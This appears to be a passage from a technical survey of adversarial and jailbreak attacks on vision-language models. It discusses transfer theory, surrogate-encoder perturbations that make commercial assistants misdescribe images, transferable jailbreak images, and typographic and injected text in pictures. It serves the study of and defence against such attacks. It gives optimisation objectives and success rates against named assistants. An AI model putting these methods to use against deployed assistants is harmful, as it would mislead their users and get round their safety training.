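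R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

This ratio is the cosine of the angle between w and a rotated copy of w. A ratio of 1 means the attack keeps its full effect, 0 means it has none, and a negative value means it pushes B the wrong way.

If A's representation φ(x) is (2, 1) and its weights w are (3, 4), its score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise gives B the representation (−1, 2) and the weights (−4, 3), and its score is also 4 + 6 = 10. The change of length 1 that most increases A's score adds (0.6, 0.8) to the representation and raises the score to 15. Adding the same vector to B's representation changes its score by −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0.

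In two dimensions, a quarter-turn cancels the effect, a half-turn reverses it, and most other rotations leave some of it. But in thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. If Q is a random rotation, R averages zero, and the expected value of |R| is about √(2/(πH)). The probability that |R| is at least t is no more than 2 × exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters use H = 4,096. The expected size of the ratio is then √(2/(3.1416 × 4,096)), or about 0.012. The probability that the ratio is 0.1 or more in either direction is at most 2 × exp(−4,095 × 0.01/2) = 2 × exp(−20.475), or about 3 in a billion. An attack that raised A's score by 100 points would typically change B's score by about one point, and half the time the change would be a decrease.

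| Dimension H | Expected size of the transfer ratio | Upper bound on the chance of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.018 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 3 in a billion |
| 5,120 | 0.011 | 2 in 100 billion |

### Tests on real models

Real networks are not rotated copies of each other, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. In the first, they computed universal perturbations for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some perturbations changed the pixels, and others changed the numbers inside a chosen layer. Both kinds worked on the classifier they were computed for. The pixel perturbations did about as well or slightly worse on other classifiers, while the internal ones were ineffective even on classifiers with the same architecture.

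For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers that the attacker inserts where the model would normally receive words, and it need not correspond to any real words. They optimised soft prompts on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Because a soft prompt fits only models of the same dimension, they grouped the models into those with 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. The optimisation was unstable and often failed even on the source model. When it succeeded, the soft prompt almost never worked on another model in the group.

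Gupta and colleagues then repeated the experiment with closely related models. They fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at intervals, which gave them 13 versions. Soft prompts transferred easily between these versions, and many worked as well on a second version as on the one they were made for. The researchers also compared the internal vectors that pairs of models computed for the same texts. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between fine-tuned versions, meaning that the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

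A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of the arrows and ignores rotation. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. They had arranged the texts in nearly the same pattern but rotated it differently, which is very close to the situation in the derivation.

Gupta and colleagues compared text with images as attacks on VLMs. They took 16 Prismatic VLMs whose language models had been tuned for safety, optimised text suffixes on pairs of them and tried each suffix on the other 14. All eight suffixes transferred to other VLMs, including ones with different encoders and families of language model, although the strength of the transfer varied by target. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same suite of models and got almost no transfer from images, even with eight source models instead of two.

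The text and image attacks are not directly comparable, because the models received no image during the text attacks and the suffixes did not pass through an encoder or a connector. The experiment shows that the language models inside these VLMs share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with text, but it does not by itself explain why images fail to exploit them.

Soft prompts give the attacker a great deal of freedom, so their failure on unrelated models fits both Gupta and colleagues' explanation and the one based on too much freedom. Their success between fine-tuned versions of one model favours the first explanation, because the attacker had just as much freedom there and only the similarity of the models had changed. Altered images also transfer between classifiers despite having hundreds of thousands of adjustable values. Freedom may still make transfer less likely by letting the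 search find solutions that work on only one model, but it does not prevent transfer by itself.

### Is an image an input or an internal change?

In the derivation, a change to the input transfers perfectly between the two networks. An image is an input to a VLM, so an image jailbreak should work on both. To reach the opposite conclusion, Gupta and colleagues must also assume that an optimised image works like a direct change to the numbers that reach the language model.

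Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how text and images enter a VLM. Text passes through a tokenizer, which splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Llama, Gemma and Mistral have different vocabularies, so the tokenizer is only loosely "shared", as the paper calls it, but each model receives the same characters and has learned what they mean from enormous amounts of text. An image passes through a connector trained for one particular VLM, so different models turn the same pixels into vectors that point in unrelated directions.

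The derivation can be adapted to two VLMs that share a language model but have different connectors. The attacker finds noise that shifts the first connector's output by d, which pushes the language model towards the answer the attacker wants. In the second VLM, the same noise shifts the connector's output in another direction, Qd. The effect on the answer is again w · Qd, which will be close to zero if the two directions are unrelated.

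An ordinary photograph of a cat also produces different numbers in each VLM, yet both report a cat. This is probably because each language model learned to interpret its own connector's output from a large number of real pictures. That training did not make the two VLMs agree about noise. The derivation differs most from real VLMs in that A and B agree on every possible input.

Gupta and colleagues found some direct evidence for the premise. They showed VLMs 100 small photographs and compared the models' internal representations at several stages. Just after the connector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer of the language model, representations were highly similar again among VLMs built on the same language model. In another test, they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the numbers that the language model receives in place of an image. These attacks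 transferred between VLMs, as expected if the language models are closely related and the connectors cause the mismatch. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, attacks failed to transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two, which also points to the connector.

The premise is still hard to apply to a new attack. Pixel noise counts as an attack on the input when the target is a classifier but as an attack on the representation when the target is a VLM, mainly because it transfers between classifiers and not between VLMs. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to measure how well the models' representations align before testing the attack. Gupta and colleagues measured alignment, but their measures do not yet give a threshold above which an attack should transfer. They also studied only VLMs with connectors. They suggest that Chameleon's image representations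 differ between models too, but they did not test this. Chameleon is an awkward case because it converts images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which should make images behave more like text.

The aim of the attack may matter as much as the type of input. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues point out that other researchers who found transfer either had less ambitious goals, such as generally toxic output or one wrong answer about one picture, or changed the content of the image. They say it is still unclear which difference is decisive.

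### What random rotation leaves out

The calculation assumes that Q is completely random, as if each model's internal directions were set by chance. Models trained on similar data probably differ in more complicated and more predictable ways.

A rotation is a reasonable approximation of the difference between two networks' internal representations. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) starts from the observation that successful networks trained on similar tasks and data arrange their inputs in similar ways. *Relative Representations* (2024) describes the remaining difference as usually close to a rotation plus a change of scale. Connecting the first half of one network to the second half of another requires converting between their two sets of numbers, and according to *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024), a rotation is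 in most cases the best choice.

The rotation between two models is fixed, so someone with access to both can work it out. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) estimates it by comparing how the two networks represent the same inputs. In the simple case, an attacker who knew the rotation Q could apply it to the attack and recover its full effect. This is little help against a commercial assistant, whose internal representations are hidden. But the mismatch protects a model only while its internals stay private, so it does not protect open models.

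Training data may also give different models the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes transfer to networks storing more features than they have dimensions. The features have to overlap, so a change that strengthens one also affects others. Which features overlap depends on which tend to occur together in the data, so models trained on similar data should have similar overlaps.

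In that paper's experiments, attacks became more effective as features overlapped more, and with no overlap none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. When the experimenters forced one class to stay separate from the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs. An attack on the input exploits the angles between features, and a rotation doesn't change those angles. If an attack works on one model but fails on another, the two models must therefore differ by more than a rotation, at least in how they respond to unusual inputs.

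*FORCE* (2025) looks for that difference in the early layers of VLMs. It blends the internal features of a successful jailbreak image with those of an ordinary picture and measures how much blending it takes to stop the attack. The attack still works after a fair amount of blending near the output, but a small change in the early layers stops it, apparently because it relies on features that only that model has. Such a fragile attack should weaken gradually as the model changes, as Schaeffer and colleagues saw across successive checkpoints. This explanation is compatible with a mismatch at the connector, since an image could depend on both the connector and these early-layer features.

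Some attacks on the input transfer better than others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested more than 10,000 text jailbreaks on 20 open language models and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both placed the same harmless prompts close together. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model tended to work on another if the two were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

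Angell and colleagues also trained models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests. This made the models more similar and jailbreaks transferred better between them, which suggests that similarity helps to cause transfer. Their similarity measure ignores rotation, so A and B in the derivation would count as perfectly similar. Text attacks would transfer between A and B, but direct changes to their representations would not. The two papers are therefore consistent if attacks on the input need models that organise information alike, and changes to representations also need models whose directions match.

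### A prediction about readable content

This explanation implies that readable content, as used in the capability-based attacks in the survey by Ye and colleagues, should transfer better between models than optimised noise. Suppose the restaurant owner prints "recommend the soup" on the menu. Two VLMs will represent those words with different numbers, but developers train both models to read text in pictures, and each connector has learned to pass the words on in a form its own language model can use. The attack relies on this shared ability, whereas optimised noise has no meaning outside the model the attacker used to compute it.

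This is an inference from the theory. Schaeffer and colleagues used only optimised images, and Gupta and colleagues used only text for their input attacks on VLMs, so neither group tested it. The closest support comes from text jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the later version of Angell and colleagues' work, found that jailbreaks asking the model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Persona jailbreaks use ordinary language that every model has learned, whereas a cipher works only on models that can decode it.

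If the prediction is right, it would explain the better transfer that Ye and colleagues claim, though for a slightly different reason from theirs. They attribute it to the attacker working without knowledge of the model's architecture. On Gupta and colleagues' account, the attack transfers better because it uses content that many models interpret in the same way, and the attacker's ignorance contributes nothing. An attacker with full access to the weights could write the same words on the menu and get the same transfer.

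The prediction covers only whether a model can read the message. A model that is worse at reading small or faint print may miss words that a better one reads, so typographic images could fail on weaker models and work on stronger ones. A model that reads the words correctly may also decline to follow them. Two assistants could both read the instruction about the soup, and one could recommend the soup while the other warns the traveller that the menu contains a message for AI systems.

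## Perturbations computed on surrogate models

In 2024, noise optimised on a surrogate model mostly failed to jailbreak commercial assistants, as would be expected if it meant nothing outside that model. Attackers have had far more success at making models misdescribe pictures. *One Attack to Fool Them All*, which introduced O-Attack in September 2026, gives an example in which the researchers slightly altered a photograph of a motorboat, using only open encoders and a picture of sheep in a field as the target. When they asked commercial assistants to describe the result, GPT-5.4 reported three sheep peeking out of a trailer, and Claude reported three sheep in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top.

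### Borrowing another picture's features

The attacker needs two pictures, a source that people will see and a target that shows what the model should report. An open encoder such as CLIP produces a list of numbers for each square of an image and another list that summarises the whole image. The attacker adjusts the source's pixels until its summary points in nearly the same direction as the target's, and hopes that the commercial assistant's unknown encoder will process the altered picture in the same way.

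With M surrogate encoders V₁ to V_M, a source x and a target x*, the simplest version is:

choose δ to maximise (1/M) × Σ cos( Vₘ(x + δ), Vₘ(x*) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and the limit ε on pixel changes still applies. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) write the same goal as a sum, over the surrogates, of the distance between the altered source and the target.

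The attacker follows the gradient as in a white-box attack, but the gradient passes only through the surrogate encoders. The calculation doesn't need a language model, a user question or a target sentence. If the attack works, the assistant's language model writes the sentence about sheep because the features it receives resemble those of a sheep photograph.

*VEAttack* targets only the image encoder, pushing an image's features away from their original values. It lowered performance by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on visual question answering. The attack is untargeted and assumes that the attacker knows which encoder the model uses. Someone attacking GPT-5.4 doesn't know this, so the perturbation has to work on encoders in general.

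### Why ensembles, transformations and local features help

Suppose the attacker can make only one of two changes to a picture. The first raises the similarity score by 0.5 on the first surrogate and does nothing on any other encoder. The second raises it by 0.3 on every encoder. An attacker who uses only the first surrogate picks the first change and gains nothing on the target. With three surrogates, the first change raises the average score by about 0.17 and the second by 0.3, so the attacker picks the second, which transfers to the target.

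An average can still hide a weak spot. Two perturbations might score (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) and (1.0, 1.0, 0.4) on three surrogates. Both average 0.8, but the second would do badly on a model that resembles the third surrogate. O-Attack therefore also penalises disagreement between the scores, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* gives a mathematical reason. If the target's score is some weighted average of the surrogates' scores, then:

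target's score ≥ μ − √κ × σ

Here μ is the plain average of the scores, σ is their standard deviation, and κ is an upper bound on a measure of how uneven the weights are. With three surrogates, κ is 0 if the target behaves like an equal mix of them and 2 if it behaves exactly like one of them. With κ = 2, the first perturbation is guaranteed to score at least 0.68 on the target, and the second at least 0.4. The guarantee depends on the target resembling a mix of the surrogates, which nobody has shown for a commercial model.

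Random transformations work in a similar way. At each step, the attacker crops, resizes, brightens or tints the image before passing it to the surrogates. This favors perturbations that suggest a sheep at several sizes and brightness levels over those that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. It also makes the perturbation more likely to survive any resizing by a commercial service.

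Many images can share nearly the same summary on one encoder, but some of them have features very different from the target's on another encoder. Also matching the local features of individual patches rules out many of these images. The patches rarely line up, since the boat may be on the left of one picture and the sheep on the right of the other, so Jia and colleagues group similar patches and match each group to its closest counterparts.

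In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that aiming at a sharp target from the start traps the search in details specific to the surrogate. They therefore begin with a coarse version of the target and sharpen it in stages.

Jia and colleagues removed parts of their attack, IAU-FOA, one at a time and tested each version on 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models:

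| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% |
| Equal weight for every surrogate | 80.0% |
| No local features | 69.2% |
| No brightness or colour changes | 67.5% |

Local features and transformations clearly help. The weighting of the surrogates matters less, and random weights (81.7%) did slightly better than equal ones. The absolute rates are high because these 100 pairs were easy. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, the complete attack averaged 75.0% on the same six models, and two older attacks also scored about ten points lower than they did on the 100 pairs.

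In O-Attack's tests on six commercial models, the average success rate was 60.0% with one surrogate and 81.4% with three. Adding a fourth, another version of CLIP, raised it by less than one percentage point. Longer optimisation helped only up to a limit. When Jia and colleagues tripled the number of steps from their lowest setting, the average rose from 69.5% to 85.5%, but a further increase reduced success on all six models and lowered the average to 82.5%. The drop is consistent with the search eventually overfitting to the surrogates, although 100 pairs are too few to be sure.

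### From Bard to GPT-5.6

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on open models such as CLIP by matching an image's features to those of a target picture or text. They tested the perturbed images on other open VLMs, which they treated as black boxes. The same year, Dong and colleagues used surrogate models to attack Google's Bard, a commercial product, and their images misled it 22% of the time. Any wrong description counted as a success, which is a much easier goal than making Bard report a particular scene.

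Two attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, became the usual baselines. M-Attack matches random crops of the source to the target on several CLIP encoders, and FOA-Attack, an earlier version of IAU-FOA, adds local features. Li and colleagues, who developed M-Attack, report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *VCP-Attack*, by Zhao, Du and colleagues, reports 95.6% on GPT-4o for a related method and an average of 83.1% on three commercial models, with changes of up to 16/255.

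Newer models have proved harder for these older attacks. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reran M-Attack and FOA-Attack on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, and their success rates averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. O-Attack averaged 77.1% with the same three CLIP surrogates. All three attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16/255, and each tried to make the models describe 1,000 source pictures as if they were 1,000 randomly chosen target pictures. The attacked model described both the altered source and the target picture, and a language model, which the paper does not name, rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

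Two other attacks from 2025, COA and AnyAttack, averaged 0.6% and 2.1% in the same test. These failures serve as a control, showing that the judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success. In these results, "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, a small and cheap version, and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet, not the larger Opus.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five newer commercial models and published the results in October. They again used 1,000 pairs and a limit of 16/255, and counted a GPT-4o score of at least 0.5 as a success. Their five surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the vision-only encoder DINOv2 and a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, both from 2026, were the strongest earlier attacks in their tests.

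| Target model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted the older attacks better than GPT-5.5, which MPCAttack had fooled 45.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was only slightly more resistant than Opus 4.8, which the same attack had fooled 72.4% of the time. A new generation of models can therefore make an existing attack less effective without removing the vulnerability it exploits.

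O-Attack has higher averages than IAU-FOA, but the two papers tested different sets of models, so the averages don't establish which attack is stronger. Even on the three commercial models the papers have in common, the same older attacks score differently. In each cell below, the first figure comes from *One Attack to Fool Them All* and the second from Jia and colleagues.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
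|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1% / 21.9% | 42.8% / 42.5% | 38.2% / 31.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 46.5% / 38.3% | 76.4% / 63.0% | 66.7% / 50.6% |
| MPCAttack | 43.5% / 39.0% | 76.7% / 62.1% | 77.6% / 67.5% |
| O-Attack | 77.2% / – | 81.6% / – | 80.9% / – |
| IAU-FOA | – / 67.2% | – / 74.4% | – / 78.9% |

Jia and colleagues' figures for the older attacks are lower in every case, by up to 16 points, even though they gave M-Attack more surrogates. The cause could be the judge, the choice of target pictures or changes in the commercial services. O-Attack's lead over IAU-FOA is no larger than these differences, so the results don't show which attack is better. In both papers, though, the newest attacks succeed on these three models well over half the time.

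### What counts as a success

The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details. A success therefore means the model reported roughly the subject the attacker intended, and traces of the source image often remain. In one of O-Attack's examples, models described an altered image of a toy fire engine as geese on the water, but many of them added a brightly coloured dock or boat beside the geese. Gemini described that picture as a surreal composite, and another model described a different altered image as distorted and glitched. Success rates fell at higher thresholds and approached zero on many models at the strictest settings.

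These attacks also need a fairly large pixel budget. O-Attack's average on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when changes were limited to 8/255. The earlier white-box attacks on OpenFlamingo often succeeded at 1/255, so attackers without access to the target need to make more visible changes.

The effect carries over to questions the attacker did not anticipate. When six commercial models answered ordinary questions about 300 pictures, their accuracy was 60.7% on the originals and 16.1% on versions altered with O-Attack. An attacker who hides such an altered picture in a web page would not need to guess what the user will ask.

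### Measuring how alike the encoders are

*One Attack to Fool Them All* also used CKA, which ignores rotation, to measure how closely surrogates resemble their targets. The researchers ran 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP surrogates and two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared the last five layers of their encoders.

The surrogates resembled their targets most closely before the final layer, where nearly all previous attacks had matched features. For the larger CLIP model and InternVL-3.5, some pairs of slightly earlier layers were more alike than the final pair. Within CLIP, image and caption representations also matched about as well, or better, in some of these earlier layers as in the final one. O-Attack therefore matches features across several late layers. In a version that did not randomly vary the surrogates, matching several layers of the vision encoders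 raised the average success rate from 60.7% to 71.2%.

These measurements make the choice of layers plausible, but they cover no commercial models. LLaVA is also an easy case because its encoder is a version of CLIP. According to the paper, high CKA does not guarantee transfer.

### Changing what a model sees, or what it will do

The jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested almost never transferred, even with eight surrogates. O-Attack, a misdescription attack that uses one surrogate, succeeds more than half the time on commercial models. The most likely reason is that the attacks have different goals. O-Attack changes what the model recognizes in an image, while a jailbreak image is meant to make the model break a rule.

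In the derivation by Gupta and colleagues, network B is a rotated copy of network A, and a push that works inside A can have no effect inside B. A misdescription attack, however, aims at another picture rather than in a fixed internal direction, and B has its own representation of that picture. Suppose A represents the boat as (1, 0), the sheep as (0, 1) and the altered boat as (0.6, 0.8). The altered boat's similarity to the sheep is 0.8. A quarter-turn gives B the representations (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The coordinates change, but the altered boat's similarity to the sheep is still 0.8.

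If the altered boat image produces sheep-like features in the target's encoder, the connector and language model process them as they would features from a real photograph of a sheep. A jailbreak image has no equivalent photograph to imitate, because no ordinary photograph makes every model ignore its safety training. The attacker has to find an unusual input that makes one particular language model more likely to comply.

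Gupta and colleagues say that transfer needs geometric alignment. For misdescriptions, that alignment may come from shared visual meaning, since different encoders place images of sheep near other images of sheep and away from images of boats. This is an inference, but it fits the results. M-Attack succeeded on 73.9% of pairs with LLaVA-1.6, which uses CLIP, and on only 12.6% with ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

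When amplified, O-Attack's perturbations show contours and object-like structures from the target picture, whereas those of several older attacks look more like irregular texture. Part of what transfers may be a very faint drawing of the target. That would make the distinction between pixel noise and readable content less clear, since many models would interpret a faint drawing of a sheep, for example, in the same way.

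IAU-FOA transfers even though an image of 224 by 224 pixels can take up to about 10^228,600 forms when changes are limited to 16/255. The number of possible forms, which Schaeffer and colleagues suspected as the cause of their failures, therefore does not explain the difference. Imitating a target image seems to make it easy enough to find a perturbation that works across models.

Commercial models' safety training could also explain part of the gap. It trains a model to refuse harmful requests but does little to stop it from wrongly reporting sheep in an image. A jailbreak image could therefore affect the model as intended and still fail because the model refuses the request. Safety training cannot explain Schaeffer and colleagues' results, because their target models had no safety training on images.

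The attacks differ in method as well as goal. Misdescription attacks use random transformations and compute their perturbations on encoders alone, while most jailbreak attacks compute theirs on a whole VLM. The cleanest test would use the same surrogates, transformations and pixel budget for both goals, but none of these papers includes such a test.

### Jailbreaks that transferred

Two papers have reported jailbreak perturbations that work on other models. *FORCE* computed images on LLaVA-1.5 with changes of up to 32/255, twice the limit used in the misdescription attacks. It tried up to 100 images for each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. An image worked only if the reply contained no stock refusal and a classifier judged it harmful.

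| Target models | FORCE's success rate across three sets of requests |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP, Idefics3 | 28–92% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL | 2–28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–5% |
| GPT-5 | 1–3% |

The high rates come from models built much like LLaVA, and repeated attempts account for a large part of them. On one set of requests, success on LLaVA-1.6 fell from 69% to 26% when the attacker had only one attempt. On the three commercial models, a single attempt worked on between 0% and 3% of requests. FORCE's reported average improvement over ordinary PGD on commercial models is 70%, but in several cases this means going from one success in 100 requests to two.

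Comparing with O-Attack removes one of the differences between jailbreaks and misdescriptions, because both attacks can run on a single surrogate. With one CLIP encoder, half the pixel budget and one attempt, O-Attack averaged 60.0% on six newer commercial models. This supports the idea that the attack's goal matters, though O-Attack also uses more elaborate transformations.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial images on an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and tested them on thirteen categories of requests, with GPT-6 as the judge. Over five runs, the attack's average success rate was 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are far above FORCE's on the previous generation of commercial models, and they are the strongest evidence against a sharp divide between misdescriptions and jailbreaks.

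It is unclear how much of this is transfer. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as learning from the target model's responses to earlier images, which is feedback that a pure transfer attack doesn't use. In their tests on open models, removing one of the two parts that learn from these responses cut the success rate on InternVL3.5 from 70.0% to 39.3%.

The requests also make the average hard to interpret. They come from MM-SafetyBench, which appears to count some ordinary advice as unsafe, and the attack scored 59.8% on financial advice and 56.1% on legal opinions against GPT-5.6. But it also scored 44.5% on malware, so those categories can't explain the whole result. The tests on commercial models didn't include an unaltered picture for comparison, so they don't show how often the models comply without an attack.

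Zhang and colleagues also retested FORCE, this time computing its images on Qwen3-VL-8B. It succeeded on 66.1% of requests with InternVL3.5 and 74.6% with Gemma 3, while plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time on both. Those rates seem inconsistent with the near-total failures of 2024, and FORCE achieved them without the feedback that complicates the other results. Oddly, FORCE did slightly better on Gemma 3 than on Qwen3-VL, the model used to compute the images. Gemma 3 may be easier to jailbreak, since Zhang and colleagues' own white-box attack also did better on it than on Qwen3-VL.

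The comparison with FigStep, which writes the request into the picture, is the result that fits least well with the survey's claim that readable content transfers better. On the same requests and with the same judge, FigStep succeeded only 17.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half the rates of Zhang and colleagues' perturbations. FigStep is an older method that developers have had time to train against, and it had no feedback from the target. Still, readable content did not always work better, even on models whose weights the attacker could not see.

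## Words written in images

FigStep and most of the other capability-based attacks in the survey by Ye and colleagues depend on a model's ability to read text in pictures. Some attackers put a false label next to an object so that the model reports the label instead of the object. Others write a request into an image, hoping the model will answer what it would refuse if typed. A false label can work on any model that reads text and relies on it, but a written request also needs a gap in the model's safety training, which developers can try to close.

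### How models learned to read

CLIP learned to read as a by-product of its training. Its developers trained it to match pictures with their captions. Many pictures contain words that also appear in the caption, such as the name on a shop front, so reading them makes the matching easier. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing this first. They also found that some of CLIP's neurons, its individual computing units, respond to an idea in more than one form. One responded both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

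VLMs built on CLIP started with the ability to read text in images. Developers then trained it further because people want assistants that can read receipts, road signs and screenshots. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading VLMs in *Reading ≠ Seeing* and found that they read text with near-perfect accuracy but were consistently poor at recognising font styles.

All capable models can read words in images, so an attack that relies on this skill should transfer well, as Gupta and colleagues' theory predicts. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) similarly argues that, in driving systems, written words transfer better than gradient-based perturbations because VLMs connect words in an image with the same words in ordinary text.

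### Labels that override the picture

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short captions, such as "a photo of a meerkat", and choosing the closest. When Goh and colleagues wrote the word "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, OpenAI considered the weakness peculiar to CLIP and blamed its joint training on text and images.

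Many vision-language models are vulnerable to misleading text in images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. Text added by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting, so an attacker can put a sticker on the object instead of editing a digital image.

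A VLM can handle misleading writing in an image somewhat better than the encoder inside it. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) compared CLIP with VLMs that use the same encoder and found that the VLMs could partly separate the object from the writing. More informative prompts also shifted their attention towards the object. This suggests that the encoder's output still contains information about the object, even when the writing dominates CLIP's classification.

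Early attackers picked wrong labels at random. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) had VLMs choose the labels instead. They asked a model which wrong answer looked most like the right one, or asked it for a wrong label and a reason to believe it. One such label identified a Volkswagen as an Audi and explained its old look as a modern take on an old design.

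Qraitem and colleagues tested four models on photographs of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. Each model had to pick the right answer from a list that included the false labels. They put the writing in white strips above and below each photograph so that it didn't cover any of the image.

| Model | Accuracy with no label | Random wrong label | Wrong label with a reason, from GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
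| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 22.4% |
| Average | 52.9% | 36.4% | 19.7% |

The open models could not produce a label with a reason, so GPT-4V wrote the labels and reasons for all four models. In the last column, therefore, only GPT-4V was attacked with text it had written itself, and the other three results show that the attack transfers between models. The attack required no computation on the target models.

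Random labels had little effect on GPT-4V, but its accuracy fell by 40.9 percentage points when the label came with a reason that fit the picture. When Qraitem and colleagues used a reason written for another photograph, GPT-4V did about as well as with no reason, whereas the weaker models did worse with any added explanation. Better language skills seem to protect a model from crude labels but not from plausible ones.

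GPT-4V was more robust than LLaVA, but by less than Qraitem and colleagues suggest. Both models lost 40.9 percentage points of accuracy, which was 56% of GPT-4V's starting accuracy and 81% of LLaVA's. The paper calls GPT-4V much more robust by comparing a 41% loss with an 80% loss, but the first figure is in percentage points and the second is relative to starting accuracy. MiniGPT-4 lost the least, probably because it reads text poorly, although its low starting accuracy also left it less to lose.

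Telling the models to ignore the writing recovered some of GPT-4V's lost accuracy and a little of LLaVA's, but made InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 less accurate. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead gives the instruction to the vision encoder, before a false label can dominate the image's features, and reports better resistance to such labels.

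Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against false labels, because identifying an object as an iPod is not harmful. The model has to learn when to treat writing as evidence about an object. This is hard to put into a rule because the label on a jar of white powder may be the only way to tell sugar from salt.

### Requests that a model would refuse if typed

The FigStep attack pairs an image of the forbidden request with a harmless typed message that directs the model to the task in the image. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with prompt injection, where the writing in the image competes with what the user asked.

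Gong and colleagues tested FigStep with 500 questions on ten forbidden topics, and it succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models. That success rate can't be credited to the picture alone. Three of the models were versions of MiniGPT-4, whose refusals were already weak in the tests by Qi and colleagues. FigStep also rewords the request, and the new wording may itself make a model more willing to answer. Gong and colleagues report that moving a single harmful word into a picture was not enough to jailbreak VLMs whose language models had strict safety training.

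The benchmark *MM-SafetyBench* lets researchers compare images made by an image generator, images of written keywords, and images that combine the two. Ye and colleagues tested all three kinds on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on Janus-Pro-7B, a DeepSeek model that both interprets and generates images.

Five of the thirteen categories are barely harmful: financial advice, legal opinions, health consultation, government decisions and political lobbying. LLaVA's ASR on financial advice was 97.00% with a generated picture and 99.40% with written words, so an attack could hardly raise it. The table gives the averages with and without these five categories.

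| Model and categories | Generated picture | Written words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all thirteen | 45.37% | 71.52% | 72.14% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, without the five | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, all thirteen | 46.07% | 78.09% | 79.94% |
| Janus-Pro-7B, without the five | 21.5% | 70.0% | 67.7% |

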